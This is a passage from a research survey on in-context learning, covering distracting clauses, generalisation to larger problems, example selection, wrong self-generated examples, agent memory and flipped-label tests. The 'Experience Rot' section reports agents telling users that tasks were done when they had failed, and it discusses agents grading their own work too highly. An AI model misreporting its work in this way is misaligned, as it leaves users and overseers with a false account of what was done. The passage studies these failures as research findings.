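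Both models in that table date from 2024, but tests in Bangla found losses in somewhat newer ones too. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%, though the test had only 60 problems. *DAGGER* (2026) put five worked examples in the prompt, and distractions still lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. The most harmful distractions were quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the question.

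Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 no longer get a school problem written in English wrong because of a clearly irrelevant clause, and GPT-4o may never have done so often. But none of these newer tests put solved versions of the same question in the prompt. The original study's most surprising result, that eight near-identical examples made no difference, still rests on models from 2024 and on clauses that other researchers can't inspect.

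### Wrong plan or wrong arithmetic?

A model that fails on a changed problem may never have had the method, or it may have had the method and made a mistake carrying it out. Qu and Gomes examined the internals of Llama-3.3-70B to find where a distracting clause causes the error.

One of their problems shows the difference between a bad plan and an arithmetic slip. Fog spreads across a city 42 miles wide, advancing 3 miles every 398 minutes, so it needs 398 ÷ 3 × 42 = 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With some randomly chosen attention heads switched off, the model set up the right calculation but slipped in the arithmetic and got 5,570. With a different group of heads off, it followed a bad plan and answered 398, which is the time needed to cover only 3 miles.

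Qu and Gomes used activation patching to locate the effect of the clause. They took 346 pairs of problems where the model was right with the neutral clause and wrong with the distracting one, and pasted its activations for the neutral question into its run on the distracting version. Patching in the first 22 of the model's 80 layers fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it restored only about 10%. In other tests, the model connected numbers to its planned operations at around layer 40. The distracting clause had therefore changed the plan before the model filled in any numbers.

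They also doubled the output of 134 heads that push against the sentence where the model first uses the irrelevant number. This corrected 51% of the wrong answers, compared with 19% when they doubled random heads in other layers. The intervention is crude, since doubling the heads that push *towards* that sentence also corrected 33%.

Neither explanation fits these results well. The model could use the method, since it solved 95% of the problems without the clause. Adding the clause led it to use different operations, not to make arithmetic mistakes. The prompts contained no solved examples, so it's an open question whether the same thing happens after eight of them.

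### More steps and larger numbers

An extra clause can also make a problem harder by changing the calculation. In another set from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The next version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the same call costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. A third version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

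| Model | Original clauses | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

Putting examples with one added clause in the prompt didn't raise accuracy on problems with two added clauses. Training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause lowered its accuracy on the harder ones. But o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, showed no decline in accuracy on the harder problems, so this failure was already disappearing in 2024.

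Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested versions that changed the names and numbers but not the clauses. They reported that every model did worse on these than on the original 100 problems, and took this as a sign that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which accounted for half of the cases that remained significant. Those models may have done worse at least partly because of the arithmetic.

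The format of the examples mattered too. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions of the eight examples in four other formats, two of which had the model write Python code and leave the arithmetic to the computer. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the four formats. A drop can be real without being significant in a test with 100 original problems, but such a drop is weak support for a general claim about reasoning.

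### Stacks taller than the ones in the examples

A problem can also change only in size. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a program has to rearrange blocks one at a time. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. To stack A, B and C from bottom to top, the program picks up B, puts it on A, then picks up C and puts it on B. The same method works for a stack of any height.

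The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the queries asked for stacks of three to 20. Stechly and colleagues varied how specific the examples were. Some showed only the list of moves, while others explained them. These are the accuracies over 261 stacking problems:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Any starting arrangement, moves only | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
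| Any starting arrangement, with a check that each move is allowed | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Any starting arrangement, with a general method (unstack everything, then rebuild) | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| All blocks on the table, moves only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| All blocks on the table, with the stacking method | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

With every kind of example, accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the prompt. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the examples stop helping beyond a handful of blocks. The models did well only on an even narrower task, where the goal was always to put the blocks in alphabetical order. An ordinary planning program solves all of these problems.

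Their figures don't quite support their other conclusion, that only the most specific examples come close to the best result. GPT-4 kept most of its gain with the general method, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general method than with the specific one. The difference is clearer between examples that give a procedure and examples that don't. Examples of checking that a move is allowed hardly helped, since they don't show which move to make next.

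### Did the models learn the method?

Falling accuracy on taller stacks doesn't by itself mean that a model failed to learn the method. A stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) moves. If a model makes each move correctly with probability s, and errors are independent, then

P(whole plan correct) = s^(2(n − 1))

| Height of stack | Moves | If s = 0.98 | If s = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 92% | 66% |
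| 10 | 18 | 70% | 15% |
| 20 | 38 | 46% | 2% |

A model that knows the method perfectly but gets one move in ten wrong would appear almost unable to solve problems with ten blocks. So we need to measure how accurate the model is on single steps.

Stechly and colleagues tested language models on simplifying nested arithmetic such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)). Every intermediate result is a single digit from 1 to 9, so there are only 118 possible one-step calculations. Five models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-4-Turbo, got all 118 right. But GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell as the expressions grew longer, even with worked examples. Stechly and colleagues infer that the model can carry out the method but didn't learn it from the examples.

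That rules out mistakes in the sums, but the model also has to find the innermost brackets, replace them with the result and copy the rest of the expression without dropping anything. These steps get harder in longer expressions, and a model could lose a bracket even if it has learned the method. A test on isolated sums doesn't measure these steps.

Another of their tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words, has the same ambiguity. On longer lists, worked examples led the model to produce the right letters but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the examples taught the model what an answer looks like, not how to work it out. But we would expect the same errors from someone who knows the procedure and loses their place.

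The scores without examples support their view better. With only an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4-Turbo got 52.5% on the letter task, compared with 51.1% with worked examples. On a task that tracks whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips, it scored 95.7% without examples and 98.9% with them. The model seems to have had these methods already, so the examples added little. On the coin task, accuracy stayed at or above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps, far beyond the four or fewer flips in earlier tests of chain of thought. In block stacking, by contrast, GPT-4 went from 5.0% with the same instruction to 59.3% with examples of the specific method. It must have learned something from those examples, though perhaps not a rule that it could apply to stacks of any height.

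Checking the model's written working line by line could separate the two explanations. Isolated errors in an otherwise correct procedure would suggest that the model made mistakes carrying out the method, while a wrong procedure would suggest that it hadn't learned the method. One could also ask the model for a short program that builds a stack of any height and run it on a computer, which would remove the mistakes in execution.

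The three models in the block test all predate reasoning models, so their scores don't indicate where a model from 2026 would begin to fail. Tests on larger problems now also need to control for output limits. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that Phi4-reasoning-plus often ran past its output limit even on moderately large logic problems. The paper counts those answers as wrong, but the model may have been applying the right method when it ran out of space.

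### When the nearest examples all lack the same part

The third kind of change is a new combination of familiar parts. A model that has seen how to book a meeting with Jake and how to look up Jake's supervisor may still fail to book a meeting with Jake's supervisor. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, use this case to explain why retrieving similar examples can make such failures more likely. If the closest stored request lacks a part of the query, the next closest is probably similar to it and lacks the same part.

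Suppose the query is "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor on Friday", and the prompt has room for two examples. Here, a stored request's similarity to the query is the number of the query's eight words it contains, with "Jake" and "Jake's" counted as the same word.

| Stored request | Words shared | Parts of the command it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A. Book a meeting with Jake on Monday | 6 | book, attendee, day |
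| B. Book a meeting with Jake on Tuesday | 6 | book, attendee, day |
| C. Book a meeting with Ann | 4 | book, attendee |
| D. Is Jake's supervisor free on Friday? | 4 | supervisor, day |

A similarity search picks A and B. Both show the same three parts of the command, and neither shows how to write the command for a supervisor. C and D are each less similar to the query, but together they contain all eight of its words and all four parts of the command.

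The method that Levy and colleagues propose combines similarity with coverage:

1. A small fine-tuned model guesses the command that the query calls for, and a program splits the guesses into parts.
2. Starting with the largest part, the program finds the most similar stored example that contains it.
3. It crosses off every part that this example covers, and removes stored examples with the same structure.
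4. It repeats this for the remaining parts until the prompt is full.

In the small case, this would choose A or B first and then D, because A already covers three parts. A simpler version skips the guess and covers the words of the query instead.

They tested both with Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on requests that combine booking a meeting with looking up who works for whom. Each prompt held up to 24 examples. The first column shows how many of the stored requests already combined the two tasks.

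| Combined requests in store | Random | Nearest | Covering words | Covering guessed parts | Covering true parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 34.0% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 77.3% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 35.7% | 51.3% | 58.3% | 73.5% |
| 32 | 2.0% | 50.3% | 69.7% | 73.5% | 75.3% |

With 32 combined requests in the store, coverage raised accuracy from 50.3% to 73.5%. On requests that needed no new combination, it raised accuracy only from 81.7% to 86.0%. The method depends on the quality of the small model's guesses. With no combined requests to train on, the small model got every command wrong, and choosing examples from its guesses did far worse than choosing the nearest ones. Choosing examples that cover the request's words avoids this problem, and it scored twice as high as choosing the nearest examples.

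Another dataset contains artificial questions, such as one about the color of a square dog. On these questions, the nearest examples scored 61.8%, compared with 69.4% for random examples and 78.1% for examples chosen for the words they covered.

The last column of the table helps show what the model learns. For it, Levy and colleagues took the parts from the correct answer, which a real system wouldn't have. Even so, Codex got only 40.7% right when no request in the store combined the two kinds, compared with 77.3% when eight did. Having the parts in the prompt evidently wasn't enough for many queries, and seeing how similar parts fit together made a large difference. That suggests a gap in the method itself, because a careless slip in writing the command should be about as likely in both cases.

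Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, found that coverage helps more widely. Their method needs no trained guesser and scores a whole set of examples by how well they jointly match the query, instead of ranking each one separately. Across seven models, it beat separate ranking by up to 17 points on average on tasks that combine parts.

Some newer models can combine parts without being shown how, as Qwen3-8B did in the made-up-word task. Coverage should still matter for these models when they can learn a part only from the prompt. For example, a model can't supply the name of a command in a company's own software if none of the retrieved examples contains it.

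## What happens when the matching example is itself wrong?

Writing solved examples by hand takes time, so many systems have a language model solve the stored questions, and some of its solutions are wrong. If a wrongly solved question is close to the query, the model tends to repeat the mistake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear account of this effect in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* and called it *misleading by similarity*.

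One experiment tested a version of GPT-3 on the 600 word problems in the MultiArith dataset, with no already solved problems to use as examples. For each problem, an embedding search found eight similar ones in the same dataset. GPT-3 answered these after the words "Let's think step by step", and its solutions went into the prompt as examples, whether they were right or wrong. A second setup used eight random problems instead.

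| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| Similar questions, GPT-3's own solutions | 82.8% |
| Random questions, GPT-3's own solutions | 86.2% |
| Hand-written examples | 91.7% |

So similar examples did worse than random ones but still better than none. With no examples, GPT-3 had got 128 questions wrong. It still got 46.9% of these wrong with similar examples, compared with 25.8% with random ones. Together with the accuracies, these rates give the number of questions of each kind:

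| Questions | Similar examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, still wrong | 60 | 33 |
| Wrong before, now right | 68 | 95 |
| Right before, now wrong | 43 | 50 |

Similar examples turned slightly fewer of GPT-3's right answers into wrong ones than random examples did. They did worse overall only because they corrected fewer of its existing errors.

One of these errors occurred on a problem about a chef who has to cook 15 potatoes and has already cooked eight. Each takes nine minutes, and the question is how long the rest will take. The correct answer is 63 minutes for the remaining seven. The retrieved examples were the same problem with other numbers, and GPT-3 had answered them with the time for all the potatoes. In one, it correctly calculated 48 minutes for the remaining potatoes, but then added the 30 minutes already spent and answered 78. GPT-3 made the same mistake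 on the query and answered 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135.

With random examples, the model answered 63. Both random examples that Zhang and colleagues print are also wrong. One adds the number of children to a restaurant bill and gets $43 instead of $35. The other, which they mark as correct, divides 35 pictures among five albums and gets 15 instead of 7. But neither mistake involves the meaning of "the rest".

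### Why errors come in groups

A model that misreads one question about "the rest" will probably misread others with the same wording. Zhang and colleagues used embeddings to sort the 600 questions into eight clusters. GPT-3 got 21.3% of all the questions wrong, but 52.3% of those in its worst cluster. If a search takes all eight examples from that cluster, on average about four will have wrong answers, and several may contain the same mistake the model is about to make.

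Their remedy, Auto-CoT, takes one question from each cluster, so only one example can come from the worst cluster. It starts with the question nearest the cluster's centre and skips questions longer than 60 tokens and solutions with more than five steps. With these examples, GPT-3 scored 92.0%, about the same as with hand-written ones.

This worked for other reasons besides variety. The limits on length reduced the average number of wrong examples from 1.3 to 0.3 out of eight. Typical questions also made better examples when all the solutions were right, with accuracy of 93.7% for the most typical questions and 88.7% for the least typical.

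Zhang and colleagues then deliberately included wrong examples. When the examples came from different clusters, accuracy didn't fall significantly even when half of them were wrong. Wrong examples from the query's own cluster reduced accuracy more. In classification, random labels had also done the most harm when the examples were close to the query.

Worked solutions also differ from labels because the reasoning has to fit the answer. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the answers among the hand-written examples, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 17.0%. Shuffling the reasoning lowered it to 43.8%, and shuffling the questions lowered it to 73.8%. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a milder test, using examples with false steps but correct final answers. The false steps made little difference on most tasks, but with 40 such examples, accuracy halved on GSM8K and on a set of questions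 about dates.

### Similar questions with better solutions

If wrong solutions are the problem, similar examples should do well once people write the solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two other datasets, and similar examples came first on both. On GSM8K, they scored 48.0%, compared with 47.6% for random ones. On AQuA's algebra problems, the scores were 39.7% and 36.2%. The leads were only about five questions out of 1,319 and nine out of 254. Zhang and colleagues also didn't try both kinds of solution on the same dataset, so the change of dataset could explain part of the reversal. Correct solutions don't always make similar examples helpful either, since the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse even with correct solutions to similar problems.

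*Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (Jin and Lu, 2024) instead improves the model's own solutions. Its method, ECHO, begins like Auto-CoT, then has the model rewrite each solution with the others as examples, repeating this until the solutions follow a common pattern. In tests on maths problems with GPT-3.5, ECHO improved as its examples became more alike, whereas Auto-CoT did not. The trend wasn't fully consistent, because ECHO did best with random examples after a single round of rewriting.

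The rewriting may have helped by correcting errors. One stored question says that Danny found 30 wrappers and now has 57, and asks how many he had at first. GPT-3.5 initially added the numbers and answered 87. After one round of rewriting, it correctly answered 27, but after 32 rounds it answered 44, so more rewriting isn't always better. If ECHO's similar examples contained fewer mistakes, its result fits the explanation by Zhang and colleagues. But Jin and Lu also describe a case on AQuA in which two of ECHO's four examples had wrong answers, and the model still scored 59.1%, six questions more than the 56.7% it scored with correct hand-written examples.

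A model can also make up the questions for its examples. *Relevant or Random* (2024) found that self-generated examples on unrelated subjects worked at least as well as relevant ones. Random biology questions raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4%. Accuracy depended most on whether the model had solved its own examples correctly.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes on problems like these and benefit less from examples. In Jin and Lu's test on GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 92.3% with no examples and 92.4% with ECHO's. Wrong examples are a greater risk on harder tasks, where models still make many errors and there is often nobody to check them.

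### Agents that reuse their own work

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Auto-CoT that received its questions in batches of 30 and added its own solutions to the store as it went. From the second batch on, it did about as well as prompting with hand-written examples. Many *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by taking actions and reading the results, now similarly record each finished task and later retrieve the records most similar to a new task as in-context examples.

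Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what such an agent should store. They ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 stored cases, mostly taken from solved training data. The table shows how often they succeeded under four rules for adding new cases.

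| What the agent adds | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every finished task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks that match the right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, although the difference on network attacks was only about three tasks out of 1,200. Storing checked successes was best for all three. Xiong and colleagues checked the agent's output against the known right answer instead of using a human reviewer. An agent in real use doesn't have that answer, so the last row shows what a very good filter could achieve.

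Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to *experience following*, meaning that the more a stored task resembles the new one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. That alone doesn't prove that the agent copies, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. A second experiment gives better evidence. They reran the driving task with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones, and success was higher. When the agent had stored everything, this gap grew as it worked through more tasks.

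In *error propagation*, a bad path leads to another bad path, which also goes into the store and can mislead the agent on the next similar task. When the store took in only checked successes, the agent came to do as well with its own stored paths as with the correct ones, and after about 2,000 tasks it did slightly better with its own.

### Who decides what is good enough to store?

Filtering by the language model's approval more than recovered the loss on hospital records but not on driving. The driving judge was instructed to approve a path that generally headed towards the goal, stayed in a drivable area and avoided collisions, and to accept small sideways or forward movements. But a path counted as a success in the test only if it was close to the correct one, so the judge could follow its instructions and still approve many failures. On hospital records, the "judge" was only the agent's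 own signal that it had finished, but it was still a useful filter.

A judge can also decide what to delete. In one test, Xiong and colleagues removed any case that the agent had used at least five times with poor results on average. When they judged results against the right answers, success rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the language model judged the results, success on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. They point out that such a judge can delete good examples as well as keep bad ones.

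Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe why an agent's grade for its own work makes a poor filter. They define the errors of the grade and of a second check as

b = r − U  (error in the agent's own grade)

ν = V − U  (error in the second check)

Here r is the grade the agent gives itself, V is the score from the second check, and U is the true value, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an agent misunderstands a question, writes a database query that answers a different one, and grades it 0.9. The true value is 0, so the agent's error, b, is 0.9. If a second model misunderstands the question in the same way and also gives 0.9, its error, ν, is 0.9 too, and the bad case stays in the store with a high grade. A useful check must therefore be accurate and make errors unrelated to the agent's. Asadolahi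 and colleagues found that stronger models graded more accurately but still tended to overrate the same cases. Running the query or looking up facts provides a different kind of evidence.

They tested a correction of this sort on BIRD, a benchmark in which the model turns questions into database queries. Accuracy was 52.4% with no memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with corrected grades. The inflated grades reduced the benefit of memory here but did not make it harmful.

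A filter also has to check whether a success will carry over to other tasks. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that learns to edit the first row after filtering a table, which fails when a table has a different sort order. Before storing anything from a run, the system checks whether the run succeeded, has evidence to support it and is likely to generalise. On web tasks, its success rate was up to 7.9 points higher than the best earlier memory method's.

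### Storing rules as well as runs

Many agents also summarise their past work as short rules, such as "heat the food before putting it on the table". A rule takes up less of the prompt than a full record and is easier to apply, but the agent has to guess it from a few runs.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared the two kinds of memory on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). The agents practised for ten rounds, adding to their memory as they went, and then attempted new tasks. The last column shows the paper's proposed design, which writes rules for each task and throws them away afterwards.

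| Model and tasks | No memory | Runs | Rules | Runs and rules | Runs, temporary rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, chores | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, chores | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
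| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, chores | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Stored runs alone beat no memory in all nine comparisons, but adding rules to them lowered success in seven. The benefit of stored runs seems to conflict with the results of Xiong and colleagues, whose agents did worse when they stored everything. But those agents started with mostly correct cases, and unchecked runs interfered with these. The agents in the nine comparisons started with nothing, so even an imperfect run could help. Their records also noted whether each run had succeeded.

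### How an error returns after its deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou argue that a wrong rule can come back after someone deletes it, which they call *error reproduction*. A rule described by Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, can illustrate this. An agent doing simulated chores had stored the rule that a task involving a lamp is finished once the object is beside the lit lamp. The rule is wrong, and the agent failed a task with it that it could solve without memory. Such a rule could return in four steps:

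1. The agent follows the rule, puts the object beside the lamp and stops. It stores a record of the run.
2. Someone notices the bad rule and deletes it, but the record of the run stays.
3. The agent later rereads its records to find new rules. It sees runs that stop at the lamp and infers the same rule again.
4. The new rule goes into the store and shapes further runs.

Marking the run as a failure may not prevent this, because the mark applies to the whole run and the agent still has to guess which step was the mistake.

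Wang, Panaganti and Zhou break the risk into three probabilities:

P(a bad rule arises this way and is stored) = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the agent's source records include a run made under a bad rule, α is the chance that it then infers a bad rule, and η is the chance that it stores that rule. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.9, the chance that the agent infers and stores a bad rule from such records is 0.18, or nearly one attempt in five. Deleting the original rule leaves the old records in place, so it may not reduce q. A filter on new rules reduces η.

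Their design makes η zero by never storing a rule. For each task, the agent retrieves similar past runs. It can read them directly, extract patterns of action or an overall strategy from the successes, or work out from the failures what to avoid. It chooses among these methods according to what has worked on similar tasks. After the task, it keeps the run and its result but discards the rules. This weakens the loop but doesn't break it completely, because a bad temporary rule can still affect the run that the agent stores.

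The best evidence for the design comes from runs that differed only in whether the agent kept its rules. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of chores when it discarded them and 26.7% when it kept them. The difference was 12.3 points for the same model on shopping, and 3.3 and 6.7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the two tasks.

There is less evidence that returning errors are the reason. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a rule as bad if success was at least 5 points lower on tasks where the agent had retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from runs with a flagged rule were flagged more often. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and the new one look bad. The researchers say this is an association and doesn't establish a cause.

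Stored rules could do harm for simpler reasons. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 approved each new rule before Qwen3-Coder-Next stored it. This raised the shopping success rate of an agent with only rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. When Wang, Panaganti and Zhou added the approved rules to their own design, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The added rules didn't change during the test, so the drop can't have come from rules reproducing themselves. The rules may have been too general for many tasks or drawn attention away from more useful records.

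### When stored rules help

Lee and colleagues got a much better result from stored rules than Wang, Panaganti and Zhou did. Their agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, averaged 79.5% without memory and 87.0% with rules across eight sets of tasks. They built the memory once, from runs made without any memory, so no rule came from a run that earlier rules had influenced. That may be one reason for the difference, but the studies also used different models and different ways of writing rules.

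Success rose further, to 90.2%, when Lee and colleagues linked each rule to the run it came from. The agent could open that run if the rule lacked detail, contradicted another rule or came from a failure. In the lamp example, the original run contradicts the rule, so an agent that opened that run could have noticed the mistake.

They also looked at 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful runs to find the cause:

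| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item in memory | 70 |
| It applied a valid item where it didn't fit | 41 |
| It misused a valid item | 45 |
| It overlooked a better item | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

About half of the failures involved something in memory, but only a fifth involved an item that was itself wrong. The 171 unrelated cases show that agents vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it usually solved, compared with 6.5% with rules and 4.5% with linked rules, so memory evidently prevented more failures than it led to.

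The second row of the table is another example of the surface-match problem. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent wrote a lesson after each task, then tried it on new cases where the lesson applied and others where it only seemed to apply. Many lessons helped in the first kind of case but did harm in the second, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Checking a lesson only on the task it came from would miss this harm, and errors built up when the agent selected lessons that way.

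Whether a rule or a full record works better also depends on the task. In *S3Gym* (2026), Shi, Tao and colleagues found that summaries helped in games where a short rule carried over from one round to the next, but full records were often better in games that required quick reactions, where details mattered.

### Is it better to delete a mistake or to label it?

Deleting a wrong record removes a bad influence but may not restore performance. *StateWise* (2026) reports 150 cases in which one record in an agent's memory was correct, wrong or missing, while everything else stayed the same. With the correct record, the agent completed 80.7% of the tasks. The wrong record lowered this considerably and led to unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm, but the success rate stayed much closer to the level with the wrong record than with the correct one, because the agent now lacked information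 it needed.

A mistake can also be useful if it is marked as a mistake in the record. In *AMBER* (2026), two web agents tried to empty a text field with a command that didn't exist, and both noted the error. One kept the note and never used the command again. The other replaced the note with one that said only that the field was empty, and issued the command eight times in total. These are individual cases rather than a measured rate, but they suggest why storing only successes isn't always ideal. The agents in the study by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou likewise learned from failures that were identified as failures.

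### Examples that used to be right

An example can also become wrong without anyone changing it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a calendar, a task list and a mail program whose interfaces changed without notice. In one case, an agent had scheduled an event by listing the participants under "attendees". The calendar then renamed this field "guests". The tool description in the prompt included the new name, but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The calendar accepted the request and ignored the unknown field, so it saved an event with no participants. The agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

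Some changes were harder to detect. For instance, the number for the highest priority on the task list might change from 1 to 4, while the documentation said only that priorities ran from 1 to 4. Across six models, agents without an earlier task to refer to had to guess, and they succeeded 63% of the time on changes like this. Agents always succeeded when their earlier task came from the current version, but succeeded 23% of the time when it came from the old one.

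Even when the documentation explained what had changed, agents with an outdated example succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time, compared with 88% to 100% for agents with no example. At most 6% of the agents with an earlier example searched the documentation before acting, whether or not the example was out of date. In 347 of 348 failures with complete documentation, the agents reported that the task was done.

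That makes these errors especially hard to filter out. The old record describes a real success, so it would have passed a check when it was stored. The new attempt fails but ends with a report of success, so an agent that grades its own work may well store it too.

Telling the agents that the software had changed barely helped. Having them read back the saved result after each action worked, but it took more than twice as many calls to the model. Xu and colleagues also tried writing the examples themselves. When an example included a step that checked the interface, agents copied that step too, and most of the loss disappeared. The agents' own records usually lacked such a step. In the cases where a field's name or structure later changed, agents had completed 135 of the 144 earlier tasks without looking anything up.

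## When does a model's training outweigh the example?

The calendar agents copied an old example even after the software had changed. Models also fail in the opposite way, when the prompt contains an example with the answer the user wants but the model gives the answer it would have given without the example. For instance, the shop that counts every review mentioning price as a complaint might include in its prompt a cheerful review about a bargain, labelled "complaint". A model may still file a similar review as praise, because cheerful reviews nearly always count as praise in the text it trained on.

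A model's *prior* is what it would tend to answer from its training alone. In most few-shot prompts the prior and the examples agree, so a right answer doesn't show which one produced it. Researchers separate the two by writing examples that contradict the prior.

### Calling good reviews negative

The *flipped-label test* swaps the labels in the examples, so that good reviews are "negative" and bad ones "positive". This short version is adapted from Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*:

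```
Review: Contains no wit
Label: positive

Review: Very good viewing
Label: negative

Review: A smile on your face
Label:
```

The last review is favourable, so the usual answer is "positive" and the answer that follows the examples is "negative". Researchers mark answers against the usual labels, so a low score means the model followed the examples. A model that is normally right 90% of the time still scores 90% if it ignores the examples, but scores 10% if it follows the swap perfectly. A score near 50% is hard to interpret, since the model might be guessing or following the examples on half of the queries.

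Swapped labels follow a very simple rule that a model could learn, unlike the random labels that barely lowered scores in the tests by Min and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues ran the test on six two-label tasks, with 16 examples of each label. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with every label swapped, so it gave the swapped label 77.5% of the time. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and the smaller models in other families hardly changed. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override their priors. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same relationship with size in models with and without chat training.

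The claim about small models is probably too strong. Accuracy changes only when one label's probability overtakes the other's, so it misses smaller shifts. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, 2023) measured the probabilities in models of 7 to 70 billion weights and found that small models respond to swapped labels too. Models learned the swapped labels to some extent but stayed less certain of them than of the usual ones, and the gap had stopped closing by the time the prompt was full.

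### How instruction tuning changes the prior

Developers fine-tune most models on requests paired with good responses, which is called *instruction tuning*. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with instruction-tuned versions called Flan-PaLM. When they swapped all the labels in the prompt's examples, PaLM scored as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance.

However, the tuned models did better than the untuned ones when the labels were the nonsense words "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. So tuning had made the models more likely to use a label in its ordinary sense when it had one, but not worse at learning from examples in general. This effect may depend on the kind of tuning, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned but readily followed swapped labels.

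*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence in the same direction. It compared tuned and untuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on tasks where the examples carry information the model can't already have, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, where examples mostly bring out something the model can already do, tuning lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that tuning creates priors too strong for examples to override, but they also suggest other causes, such as too much training on questions with a single right answer.

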